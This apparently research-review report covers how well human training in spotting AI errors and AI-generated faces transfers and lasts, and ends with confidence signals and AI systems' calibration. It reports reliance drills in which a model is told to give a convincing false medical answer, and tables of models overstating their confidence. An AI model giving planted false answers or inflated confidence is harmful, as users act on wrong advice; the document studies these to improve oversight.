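Fong and Nisbett (1991), in *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning*, had more success teaching a general rule, the law of large numbers, which implies that a large sample is a better guide than a small one. People were trained with examples from either sports or ability testing. Those tested immediately did about equally well whether the test covered the same subject or the other one.

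Others took the test two weeks later. Their performance had not declined in the subject they had trained on. It had declined significantly in the other subject, though they still did better than untrained people. A test on the day of the course can therefore overstate how far a skill carries over. The people who kept the skill seemed to remember the rule more than the details of the examples.

This rule may have carried over better than the solution to the tumour problem because people already use a rough version of it. Most sports fans, for example, know that one good game proves little. The critical thinking course described earlier relied on the same idea.

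Calibration seems to carry over less well, as the limited generalisation in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training experiment suggested. *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 54 current and recent students at an Australian school of petroleum engineering. They first answered general knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses, by giving ranges they were 80% sure contained the right answer. The researchers then sent about half of them feedback on their overconfidence and advice to give wider ranges. Everyone then took another general knowledge test and a test on petroleum engineering.

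In the trained group, the share of ranges that contained the right answer rose from 42% to about 60% on general knowledge questions. On petroleum engineering questions, the share was 50%, almost the same as in the untrained group. Babadimas and colleagues suggest that the students did not recognise that a general skill applied to their own field.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The questions had the same format in both subjects, and students received links to both tests right after the feedback, so the connection should have been easy to see. They may instead have felt that they knew their own field too well to need wide ranges. Babadimas and colleagues propose telling students to use the training in the engineering test, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

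It is also unclear how much of the skill failed to carry over. The trained students improved on their own first test by 8 points in engineering and 17 or 18 in general knowledge, which would mean almost half of the gain transferred. The untrained group did not change significantly. The groups were small, and the researchers moved two students from the trained group to the untrained one after they failed a quiz on the feedback. Many students in both groups had taken an earlier course that taught calibration, but they were no better calibrated than the rest.

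General caution may carry over to new tasks more easily than the ability to tell what one knows. Babadimas and colleagues cite an experiment by Bornstein and Zickafoose in which training on general knowledge questions made people less overconfident about their memory of an event they had witnessed, but did not make their confidence a better guide to which memories were right. A course on AI errors could likewise make people more suspicious in every subject but better at finding errors only in the one they practised.

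### Learning to spot AI-generated faces

The best measurements of how well training works when the AI system changes come from studies of AI-generated faces. These studies are relevant because people learning to spot either fake faces or wrong answers may learn the patterns of one system and then encounter another. The tasks differ in that a computer-made photograph of a person is always fake, whereas everything an assistant writes is AI-made and most of it may be right. Recognising an AI system's style therefore doesn't help a user judge whether its answer is true.

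Most of these studies used fake faces generated by StyleGAN2 (2020) or StyleGAN3 (2021). Both are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network is trained to produce images that a second network, itself trained to detect fakes, will classify as real. Midjourney and many other popular image tools use a different method called diffusion. In these studies, a hit means calling a fake face fake, and a false alarm means calling a real face fake.

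Untrained people often do worse than chance. Miller, Steward and colleagues found in *AI Hyperrealism* that people judged white AI-generated faces to be human more often than photographs of real people. Such viewers notice a difference between real and fake faces but interpret it backwards.

In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave people about five minutes of training. They showed them faces generated by StyleGAN3 with visible flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. People then judged ten faces, learned after each one whether they had been right, and saw the flaws again. Participants included ordinary viewers and "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces.

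| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary viewers** | | |
| Fakes spotted | 31% | 51% |
| d' | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Criterion c | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| **Super-recognisers** | | |
| Fakes spotted | 41% | 64% |
| d' | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Criterion c | 0.32 | −0.02 |

Trained ordinary viewers spotted 20 percentage points more fakes than untrained ones, but this only brought them from being wrong more often than right to guessing, with a d' near zero. The averages imply that they called about half of the real faces fake, slightly more than untrained viewers did. Trained super-recognisers could tell real faces from fake ones, unlike untrained super-recognisers, and the false alarm rate was about 37% in both groups. The researchers recruited the trained and untrained people separately for different experiments, so some of the difference could come from who took part.

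The training also carried over to a slightly different task, in which Gray and colleagues showed a real and a fake face side by side. Trained super-recognisers picked the fake 64% of the time, compared with 54% for untrained ones. Ordinary viewers picked it 48% of the time with training and 42% without.

### More suspicion or better discrimination

Teaching people about the flaws in fake faces can also make them doubt real ones. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 184 people to a lesson on these flaws or a coffee break. After the lesson, people spotted 79% of the fakes, up from 57%, but correctly recognised only 63% of the real faces, down from 78%. Scores in the coffee-break group barely changed.

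People spotted 25% of StyleGAN2 faces before the lesson and 63% after it. For faces from a diffusion model, the figure rose only from 89% to 95%. The d' calculated from these averages rose from about 0.1 to 0.7 for StyleGAN2 faces and stayed at about 2.0 for diffusion faces. The lesson therefore seems to have made people better at telling StyleGAN2 faces from real ones, while the small gain on diffusion faces seems to have come from a greater tendency to call any face fake. These figures are rough because each half of the test had only four fakes from each generator.

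Preliminary results from McGuire, Nightingale and Taylor (2025), in *AI Synthesised Faces*, are less encouraging. They taught people about flaws in AI-generated faces and tested them on both GAN and diffusion faces. Trained people were right 62% of the time and untrained people 55%, but their ability to tell real faces from fake ones did not differ significantly (d' of 0.34 against 0.26). Trained people were much more inclined to call a face fake (c of −0.56, compared with 0.01). These averages are consistent with a test in which about two-thirds of the faces were fake, so that calling more faces fake would by itself raise accuracy.

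Showing trainees real faces as well as fakes may limit this effect. In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, Chen, Seo and colleagues gave 237 people two training sessions. In the group that saw only fakes with their flaws pointed out, the share of real faces recognised as real fell from 59% to 54% after the second session. It fell by only about a point in the two groups that also saw real faces. Kamali and colleagues found that the intelligence analysts' lesson described earlier did not significantly increase suspicion. That lesson included seven real images among its 57 and warned analysts not to rely too much on any single sign.

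### Training on overall impressions

Two research teams have recently taught people to look at the whole face instead of searching for flaws. AI-generated faces tend to be unusually typical. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* explains that generators build new faces from patterns shared by the faces they were trained on, so the results tend towards the average.

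In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (2026), Dawel, George and colleagues used this tendency to train 45 people. According to The Martlet's *New study contributed to by UVic Different Minds Lab successfully trains humans*, trainees saw faces labelled as human or AI and rated each one for distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. Nobody told them how to use these qualities to decide whether a face was real.

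All 45 people improved on faces they had not seen in training, and their average accuracy nearly doubled. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, they must have started around or below chance (50%). Their confidence matched their accuracy only after training. A separate group took the test twice without training, and its results ruled out practice as the cause. In an online replication in Canada, accuracy rose by nearly 30 per cent in under an hour, as MacLaurin reports in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*.

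DISCERN-AI, a course from the University of Southampton, gives more explicit instructions. It takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), and covers three kinds of sign:

- signs that people misread, such as familiar, well-proportioned faces, which seem human but are more likely to be fake
- signs that people overlook, such as the polished quality of many fake images
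- signs that don't help, such as smooth skin or a smile.

*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments, with 661 people in total, on a course that includes practice on examples. People did worse than chance at telling AI-generated faces from real ones without the course, and better than chance with it. The university reports that trained people caught more of the AI-generated faces and mistook fewer real faces for AI, so the course did more than make them suspicious.

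Two of the experiments gave people either a shortened version of the course or an unrelated task, then retested them without warning 20 days later. Trained people still did better than chance. This is some of the best evidence that the effects of training people to spot AI output can last for weeks, although it doesn't show how much of the skill they had lost. Computer models that used the same signs reached 94% accuracy, better than the trainees, so the signs contain more information than people used.

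### Whether any test covered a newer generator

None of these studies trained people on one generator and tested them on a newer one. The table shows what each study used.

| Study | What people learned to look for | Generators |
|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | Flaws | StyleGAN3 |
| Rehman and colleagues | Flaws | StyleGAN2 and a diffusion model |
| McGuire and colleagues | Flaws | GAN and diffusion models |
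| Kamali and colleagues | Flaws and implausible details | Diffusion models |
| Dawel and colleagues | Overall impressions | StyleGAN |
| DISCERN-AI | Overall impressions | StyleGAN2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Flaws, comparison with real faces, or both | StyleGAN3 in training, StyleGAN3 and StyleGAN2 in the test |

Chen and colleagues came closest to testing whether the skill carries over to a newer generator, but the one they tested was older. Across the whole study, people spotted 78% of the StyleGAN3 faces and only 51% of the StyleGAN2 faces. The researchers conclude that the skills people learned from StyleGAN3 did not carry over properly to StyleGAN2.

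Their own figures, however, suggest that nearly all of the improvement carried over, as far as these averages can show. The StyleGAN2 faces came from a set without obvious flaws and were harder from the start, so it is fairer to compare gains than final scores. After one training session, the share of fakes that people spotted rose from about 68% to 84% for StyleGAN3 and from about 36% to 59% for StyleGAN2. People also called more real faces fake, but d', a measure of sensitivity that accounts for this, still rose by about 0.4 for both generators.

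The study had no untrained group, so some of the gain could have come from practice. Practice probably explains little of it, because Rehman and colleagues' untrained group did not improve between the two halves of their test. But StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 are closely related, so carrying the skill from one to the other is a smaller step than carrying it to a diffusion model, and smaller still than carrying it to the models that replace diffusion.

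A generator's name is also a poor guide to how hard its images are to spot. Untrained people spotted 31% of StyleGAN3 fakes in Gray and colleagues' experiment and about 68% in Chen and colleagues', probably because the researchers chose different images. Diffusion images vary too. Rehman and colleagues' participants found them easy, but *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used Midjourney images picked for their difficulty. The 165 people who tried its online test got only 54% right and improved little over repeated attempts. Trainers comparing an old model with a new one should therefore use typical output from both, not just the most convincing examples.

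### Signs that go out of date

Learning to spot a flaw helps only while AI systems keep producing it. Scientific American notes that visual glitches can disappear with a software update or a different prompt. People who want to deceive can also pick images that have no glitches. Gray and colleagues expect training on flaws to become less effective as generators improve. They cite two studies of morphed photographs, which blend the faces of two people. Training helped when the images still had blurred hair and jawlines, but not when the researchers had removed the blurring and taught people subtler signs, such as smooth skin.

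Some lessons contradict each other. Rehman and colleagues told people that an asymmetrical face might be fake, while Dawel and colleagues directed attention to symmetry because AI-generated faces tend to be more symmetrical than real ones. Both may be right for the images they used, since a badly rendered face can be lopsided and a well-rendered one too regular. But a trainee who remembers only that symmetry matters could easily apply the advice the wrong way round. The lessons also disagree about unnaturally smooth skin, which Rehman and colleagues treated as a warning sign and DISCERN-AI teaches people to ignore.

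Dawel and colleagues argue that overall impressions of a face may remain useful for spotting AI faces longer than flaws do, because generators produce typical faces by design. This is plausible but untested. Someone could ask a newer system for a plain, lopsided face, or its developers could train it to produce more unusual faces. In the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel says researchers still need to find out whether the training works on other AI-generated faces.

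### What should carry over between AI models

The signs of error in AI assistants' text also go out of date. Trainees might learn that one assistant becomes vague when it is wrong, but the next version may sound confident when it is wrong. A method of checking should last longer because it doesn't depend on how the answer was produced. For example, a photograph of Monica's car shows that she doesn't drive a Fiat 500, whichever AI assistant said she did.

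The table applies this reasoning to what a course might teach.

| What the trainee learned | Should it work on a new model? | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| To open a source and see whether it supports the claim | Yes, if the trainee can understand the source | Not tested across models |
| To redo a calculation or derive a result another way | Yes, if the trainee knows the method | Not tested across models |
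| A rule of reasoning, such as not inferring a cause from correlation alone | Yes | Students applied such rules to new questions 16 months later, but not to AI answers |
| Which subjects an assistant gets wrong | Only until its weak spots change | Newer models answered many of the film questions that an older one nearly always got wrong |
| What a typical error looks or sounds like | Often not | One test with faces, on an older and closely related generator, in which the skill did carry over |

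People can also carry the habit of checking over to new tasks and still miss errors. Kamali and colleagues report that general lessons in checking sources have had limited success against misinformation. They also cite a study by Aslett and colleagues that found that searching online to verify false stories could make people more likely to believe them. A user who searches for an AI's claim in the AI's own words may find pages that repeat the same mistake. Trainees therefore need practice choosing good sources and reading them critically, and both skills depend on subject knowledge.

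An employer could test whether a course carries over to a new model before switching to it. The trainer would collect both models' answers to the same questions, most of which should be answered correctly, and train some employees on the old model's answers only. Trained and untrained employees would then judge new answers from both models. If training raises d' by 0.6 on the old model's answers and by 0.3 on the new model's, half of the benefit has carried over.

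The untrained group is essential because a better model usually makes fewer and subtler errors. Trained employees may therefore score lower on the new assistant's answers than on the old one's, even if the training helps just as much. Without untrained colleagues to compare them with, the employer could wrongly conclude that the course had failed.

The test could also include a hint like the one in Gick and Holyoak's experiments. Just before judging the new assistant's answers, half of the trained employees would be told that the methods from the course apply here too. If they find more errors than the other half without raising more false alarms, the trainees had the skill but didn't think to use it without the hint, so the course needs more varied examples. If the hint makes no difference, the trainees may lack the subject knowledge to check the answers, or the course may have taught them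 signs of error that no longer appear in the new model's answers.

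## How long the skill lasts and how to maintain it

People who learn to catch AI errors may lose much of the skill within six months, and few of the trials described so far would have detected this loss. Debiasing games still had an effect after 8 or 12 weeks, and people trained to spot AI-generated faces still did better than chance after 20 days. Trained forecasters kept their lead for four years, but they received a new lesson every year and kept practising throughout.

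People forget fastest soon after learning something. They remember more if they space their practice over days or weeks instead of doing it all at once, and if they recall the material from memory instead of rereading it (retrieval practice). In an experiment that Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke published in 2006, students who read a passage twice remembered 81% of it five minutes later, while students who read it once and then tried to recall it remembered 75%. After a week, the figures were 42% and 56%. A trainer who compares two courses only at the end of the session could therefore choose the worse one.

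### When an assistant takes over the practice

People also lose skills they don't use. When they leave most of the judging to an AI assistant, they get less practice and may find it harder to notice its errors.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

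Accuracy was 21 percentage points higher with the chatbot than before the discussion. But accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. People missed more of the fakes and recognised real news about as well as before, so they had become worse at telling real news from fake.

The study is weaker evidence of lasting harm than its headline 15.3-point drop suggests. That drop comes from judgments people made straight after using the chatbot, when they may have been tired or still expecting help. Accuracy at the start of the sessions was only 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, which could be chance. The study also had no comparison group without AI, and such a group might have become less careful over the month too.

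A safer conclusion is that three sessions with a chatbot that explained the right answers produced no measurable improvement in participants' unaided judgment, though many thought theirs had improved. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as sceptical of the chatbot at first but more confident in it later. One of the 18 said in week 0 that the chatbot had taught them nothing and in week 4 that it had taught them to compare sources.

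The chatbot's style may affect how well people learn. People whose conversations included guiding questions did somewhat worse on fakes during the discussion but better on new ones afterwards. This is only a correlation, and the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, so some would probably have looked helpful by chance.

Evidence from hospitals also suggests that skills can fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so the patients examined without AI and the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods.

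Trattner describes a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues that included the comparison group these studies lacked. High-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam, taken without the chatbot, than students who had practised without AI. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this. The experiment tested how well people learn a new skill, which may differ from how well they keep an old one.

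### Lessons that still helped after a year

Some of the best evidence that people can retain this kind of skill comes from the Informed Health Choices project in East Africa. It teaches general rules for judging claims about treatments, including that one person's story is weak evidence and that a fair test compares similar groups of people. The same rules could help someone judge health advice from an AI assistant, although the project's trials did not involve AI.

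Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 120 Ugandan schools to teach the lessons or carry on as usual (*Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention*). Children aged 10 to 12 had nine 80-minute lessons in one term, with a comic-style textbook, exercises and class activities. They then took a test with two questions on each of 12 rules, and again a year later.

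At the end of term, children who had taken the lessons scored 62.4% on average, compared with 43.1% for those who had not. A year later, the averages were 68.7% and 53.0%. The adjusted difference shrank from 20.0 to 16.7 percentage points because the children without lessons had improved more. Nsangi and colleagues considered several explanations for this, including practice from the first test, but found none of them likely.

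Only 45% of children in schools without the lessons took the second test, compared with 62% in schools with them. Under the researchers' most pessimistic assumptions about the missing children, the taught children would still lead by 6.4 points. The taught children also did better on a rule that the lessons had not covered. This could be transfer, or they could have become more sceptical in general, since most of the rules give reasons to doubt a claim.

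The teaching had a smaller effect on what children said they did. A year later, children who had been taught were about 8 percentage points more likely to say they would find out what a claim was based on. They were only 4 points more likely to say they had thought about the basis of the last claim they heard, and this difference was not statistically significant. AI users might likewise remember how to check an answer but rarely do it.

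*Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) combined three later trials in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, with 244 schools and 11,344 students. The trained students had ten 40-minute lessons. In *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast* (Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues, 2020), 675 parents of Ugandan schoolchildren listened to either a podcast about nine of the rules or ordinary health announcements. The table shows how far ahead the trained group was in each study.

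| | Lead right after training | Lead a year later | Share of the lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school lessons (average score) | 20.0 points | 16.7 points | 84% |
| Secondary school lessons (share who passed) | 33.3 points | 25.6 points | 77% |
| Podcast for parents (average score) | 15.5 points | 6.7 points | 43% |

Semakula and colleagues calculate retention differently. They subtract the score expected from guessing from both of the trained group's scores, then divide the later result by the earlier one. By this measure, the parents retained 71% and the primary school children 127%. But the parents' figure includes knowledge they would have had without the podcast, and the children's includes whatever untrained children also learned during the year. To measure how much of a course's benefit has lasted, an employer would therefore need to keep a comparison group untrained until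 the delayed test.

### Why protection against misinformation fades

The effects of short lessons about misinformation often fade faster. Many of these lessons are "inoculation" treatments, which warn people about misleading techniques and show them weakened examples. The game Bad News, described earlier, is one of them.

*Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (Maertens and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments with the game. In the first, players were tested repeatedly, and the effect lasted at least three months. In the second, players went two months without repeated tests, and the effect was no longer significant. The tests may have worked as retrieval practice. *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion about a game and a video.

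A short quiz after a course may therefore be an easy way to help the skill last. But evaluators who test the same employees repeatedly may find that the skill lasts, while colleagues who took the course without the tests lose it. Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing a different random group at each delay.

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments that used this design, with 11,759 people. Some participants also received a booster about ten days after the first treatment. In one experiment, people read a text warning them about a misleading petition on climate science, and the booster was the same text. In another, they played Bad News, and the booster was a new version of the game. The table shows each treatment's effect in standard deviations.

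| | Same day | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |

The other three experiments tested a short video. The researchers conclude that texts and videos can work for a month but the game's effect fades sooner. They also found that how long the effects lasted depended mainly on how well people remembered the treatment, and less on how motivated they were to resist misinformation.

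The evidence for boosters is mixed. People who read the text twice remembered it much better than those who read it once, but were not significantly better at resisting the petition. The booster result in the game experiment was inconclusive.

Neither experiment measured quite the skill AI users need. The first measured how strongly people believed that climate scientists agree, so a participant could do well by remembering one fact. The second measured how reliable people found misleading posts, but someone who had become suspicious of all posts would also rate the misleading ones lower.

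### What may account for the difference

The school lessons took about 12 hours and the podcast about an hour and a half. The children also did exercises, discussed examples and had a teacher who could correct misunderstandings. The parents listened alone and did not practise. Semakula and colleagues think these differences explain why the children retained more, and add that adults may find it harder to give up old habits.

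Spacing is a less likely explanation for the gap between children and parents, because both groups learned over several weeks and the podcast included recap episodes. It may help explain why the effects of a single text or game faded quickly, though these were also much shorter than the school lessons.

No trial varied these features one at a time, and the treatments also differed in content. Still, the critical thinking course described earlier fits the same pattern, since it included a semester of practice and its gains lasted. If a company replaces a practical course with a podcast, it may save several hours per employee but lose most of the benefit within a year.

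### A theory of checking and retention

An assistant's accuracy could also affect what people retain. In Trattner's Verification Learning Theory (October 2026), people learn to judge claims mainly by checking the evidence before they read the correct explanation. Each check strengthens their memory of the rule they used, and that memory fades more slowly if the checks were spaced out.

How often people check depends partly on how reliable they think the assistant is. In the formula given earlier, perceived reliability combines the trainer's statement, which counts as much as k answers, with the answers the trainee has seen. A second formula gives the probability that the person checks a claim:

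probability of checking = T + (1 − T) × h

T is 1 if the question can't be answered without checking the evidence, and 0 if the person could copy the assistant's verdict. h is the probability that the person checks by choice. It falls when the assistant seems more reliable or checking takes more effort, and rises when the person trusts their own judgment more.

The theory does not give an exact formula for h. Suppose, for example, that h is 10% plus twice the perceived error rate, and k is 10. A trainer says that an assistant is right 80% of the time, but it is always right during practice. On the first claim, the trainee expects a 20% error rate, so the probability of checking is 10% + 40% = 50%. After ten correct answers, perceived reliability is (8 + 10) / 20 = 90%, and the probability of checking falls to 30%. By the 24th claim, it is 22%.

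The table gives the expected number of checks over 24 claims in this example. It also shows results from Trattner's simulation, which used 1,000 sets of assumptions. The last column is the median gain in accuracy on an unaided test 90 days later, compared with the first row.

| Practice | Checks in the example | Claims checked in the simulation | Later gain in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant is always right, and trainees know it | 2.4 | 16% | – |
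| Trainees hear that it makes errors, but it never does | 7.4 | 40% | 2.4 points |
| Trainees hear that it makes errors, and it does | 12 | 57% | 3.6 points |
| Every question requires a check | 24 | 100% | 5.8 points |

According to the theory, people learn least from an assistant they believe to be infallible. Trattner has not yet tested this on people, so the gains in the table follow from the theory's assumptions. One assumption is that people learn little from an explanation if they haven't checked the evidence first. This may be wrong for beginners, who often learn well from worked examples. The table's second row is also doubtful, because the engineering students in Bahner and colleagues' study seemed to benefit more from experiencing failures than from hearing about them.

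People who doubt an assistant might also read the explanations more carefully, and so learn more from each check. Distinguishing this from Trattner's account would take an experiment with about 530 people in each group to rule out a difference of 2 points.

The theory covers only training in which people always receive a correct explanation, not daily work.

### Why people miss rare errors

At work, wrong answers may be much rarer than in training, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by asking people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

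In further experiments, published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people raised their criterion, meaning they needed stronger evidence before reporting a target, but they were no worse at telling targets from non-targets. Several attempts to correct this failed, but a short period of practice with many targets and full feedback worked. People then kept a better criterion even when targets were rare again and feedback had stopped.

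Some of the misses may be hasty responses. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that people missed few rare targets if they could correct a response they had just given. In later experiments, some kinds of rare target remained hard to find even when people could make corrections.

The effect may be larger or smaller for checking AI answers, which is a different task from searching a picture. But research on automation found a similar pattern, with people detecting more failures when a system was less reliable. As AI assistants improve, users may therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

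### Planted errors and reliance drills

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports use software called threat image projection to add pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real bags. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the software then shows them whether it was planted. It also alerts them when they miss a planted one. This lets screeners see threats more often, gives them feedback and measures how many planted threats they catch.

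Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose something similar for AI. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly puts a mistake into an assistant's output and sees whether the user rejects it. They compare this to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. A drill has five steps:

1. Choose a mistake that is important but not obvious.
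2. Assess what could go wrong if someone acts on it.
3. Run the drill.
4. Check for harm, and explain to the user what happened.
5. Help users who missed the mistake, starting with a simple warning and moving on to a course if necessary.

An organisation can edit the answers by hand or instruct the model to give misleading ones. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o Mini to give a convincing false answer to a medical exam question about a patient's heart sounds. The model named the wrong heart condition, although it usually gets the question right.

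**Frequency.** For doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting a mistake in about one email in 1,000. A doctor who handles 50 a day would see about one planted mistake a month. The 12 in a year would give only a rough estimate of that doctor's skill, because someone who catches 75% of mistakes on average could easily catch anywhere from six to 11 of them. The organisation would learn more by combining the results for a whole department.

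Such rare drills would also do almost nothing about the low-prevalence effect. If an assistant gets 20 of 1,000 answers wrong, one planted mistake raises the error rate only from 2% to 2.1%. Raising it to 10% would mean planting mistakes in 80 correct answers. It may be better to use a few drills at work to measure performance, and to provide practice in separate short, regular sessions with many errors and full feedback. If the practice works as it did in Wolfe's experiments, people will flag more correct answers as well as more wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

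**Disclosure.** A drill is most realistic when users don't know it is happening, but their employer can still tell them that drills happen from time to time. Telling them seems fairer, and staff who discovered a secret programme might stop trusting their employer. Knowing about the drills may also make users more careful all the time, which would be useful at work but make the results a poor guide to how they would behave without drills.

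**Safe removal.** In the email example, the system would prevent doctors from sending anything during a drill, and doctors could suspend drills when a message was urgent. But a doctor might read a planted false dose and repeat it over the phone before trying to send the email. The system should therefore correct the text as soon as the doctor accepts or rejects it, tell the doctor what was wrong, and keep the false version out of patients' records. Where mistakes could be disastrous, as in the control of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would run drills only in a training environment.

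Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that employees may feel anxious if their employer could trick them at any moment. Some may also start rejecting good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. The researchers suggest explaining the purpose after each drill and watching for effects on morale.

Someone who rejects everything would always pass a drill, so an organisation should also record how often users reject correct answers.

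A failed drill also doesn't show why the user missed the mistake. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem you would have solved better alone. A doctor who didn't know the right dose could miss a planted error without being over-reliant, and a warning to be more vigilant would not help. Asking the doctor a similar question without AI some time later would help to distinguish over-reliance from a lack of knowledge.

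Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with about 150 medical students but report no results. Each student would answer 50 to 100 questions in an hour, either without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills followed by feedback. The trial would measure a drill's immediate effect, but not whether drills maintain a skill. To test that, an employer could randomly assign trained staff to occasional drills, short practice sessions or neither, and six months later compare how well each group tells the assistant's real errors from its correct answers.

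## Combining user training with changes to the AI system

A change to the AI system reaches every user at once and lasts until someone removes it, while the benefit of training is lost when employees forget what they learned or leave. The system can show how confident it is in an answer, offer a contrasting answer, decline to answer, or require users to record their own judgment before they see its advice. Showing confidence and declining to answer work well only if the system can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. The other two changes rely more on the user to spot likely errors.

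### Showing how reliable the system is

UC Irvine (2025) describes an experiment in which people estimated how likely a language model's answers to exam-style questions were to be correct. They consistently overestimated this likelihood, and the model's standard explanations did not help them judge it.

A system can show its overall record, such as "right 80% of the time", or a separate signal for each answer. An overall record can correct how much people trust the system, but it can't show them which answers to reject. In a September 2026 experiment with 917 people, reliability cards and contrasting replies reduced overconfidence, but the experiment did not establish that they improved task performance. Performance feedback usually has a similar effect.

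In a June 2026 trial, 72 physicians received ChatGPT's accuracy record and colour-coded confidence signals. All had already taken AI training, so the trial examined what such signals add to training, not whether they could replace it.

Signals about individual answers can help a lot when they are accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with a simulated AI's answer. The AI was right on ten of them. Each of its answers came with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. The stated confidence was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one on eight puzzles, and the reverse on seven.

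Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence signal matched whether the advice was right, and by 2 points when it didn't. People tended to follow wrong advice when the AI was highly confident and to reject right advice when it was only slightly confident. They used the high and low signals even though 7 of the 15 pointed the wrong way, which made them almost useless as a guide.

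The 20-point gain is more than a real system is likely to achieve, because the matching signals separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Each puzzle also had the same signal for everyone, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

An assistant's wording can partly serve the same purpose as a label. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted an assistant's wrong moves 20.7 percentage points less often when it hedged than when it gave descriptions without hedging, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Replacing generic replies with descriptive ones reduced acceptance of wrong moves by about as much (21.2 points). It also made people better at telling right moves from wrong ones, although the assistant seemed no less confident to them. Descriptions may help because they give people something to check.

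Users also differ over what "confidence" means. When Warren and colleagues interviewed people about chatbot confidence indicators, several switched between interpretations in the same interview. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high". A short lesson could explain that about 80 in 100 answers marked "80%" should be right, but the lesson is useful only if the system's percentages are that accurate.

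### How well models' confidence matches their accuracy

This often isn't true for current models. The next table draws on three tests from 2026. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) had models name the person who wrote a text. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited the answers models gave while working as agents. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a model to predict which open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, it could solve.

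| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an author | Claude Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% |
| Naming an author | GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| Naming an author | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |
| Answering questions as an agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 98% | about 82% |
| Predicting its own success on open problems | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% |

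No single correction would fit all of these cases. Fable 5.2 was right more often than its confidence implied, while DeepSeek's model was right about one-ninth as often as its confidence implied. In the audit of agents, the earlier Fable 5 was close to calibrated under ordinary conditions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

The mathematical result is an extreme case. The model estimated its chance of solving each problem before attempting it, and chose only problems it rated at 50% or more. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by predicting 50% every time. But the predictions helped to rank the problems. The model solved four of the 17 it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. An organisation with enough checked answers could keep a ranking like this and replace the misleading percentages with measured success rates.

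Relabelling a model's confidence can't make it useful if it carries no information about whether an answer is correct. For five of the six models in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence also differed greatly between models, so a high figure mostly reflected which model someone had asked.

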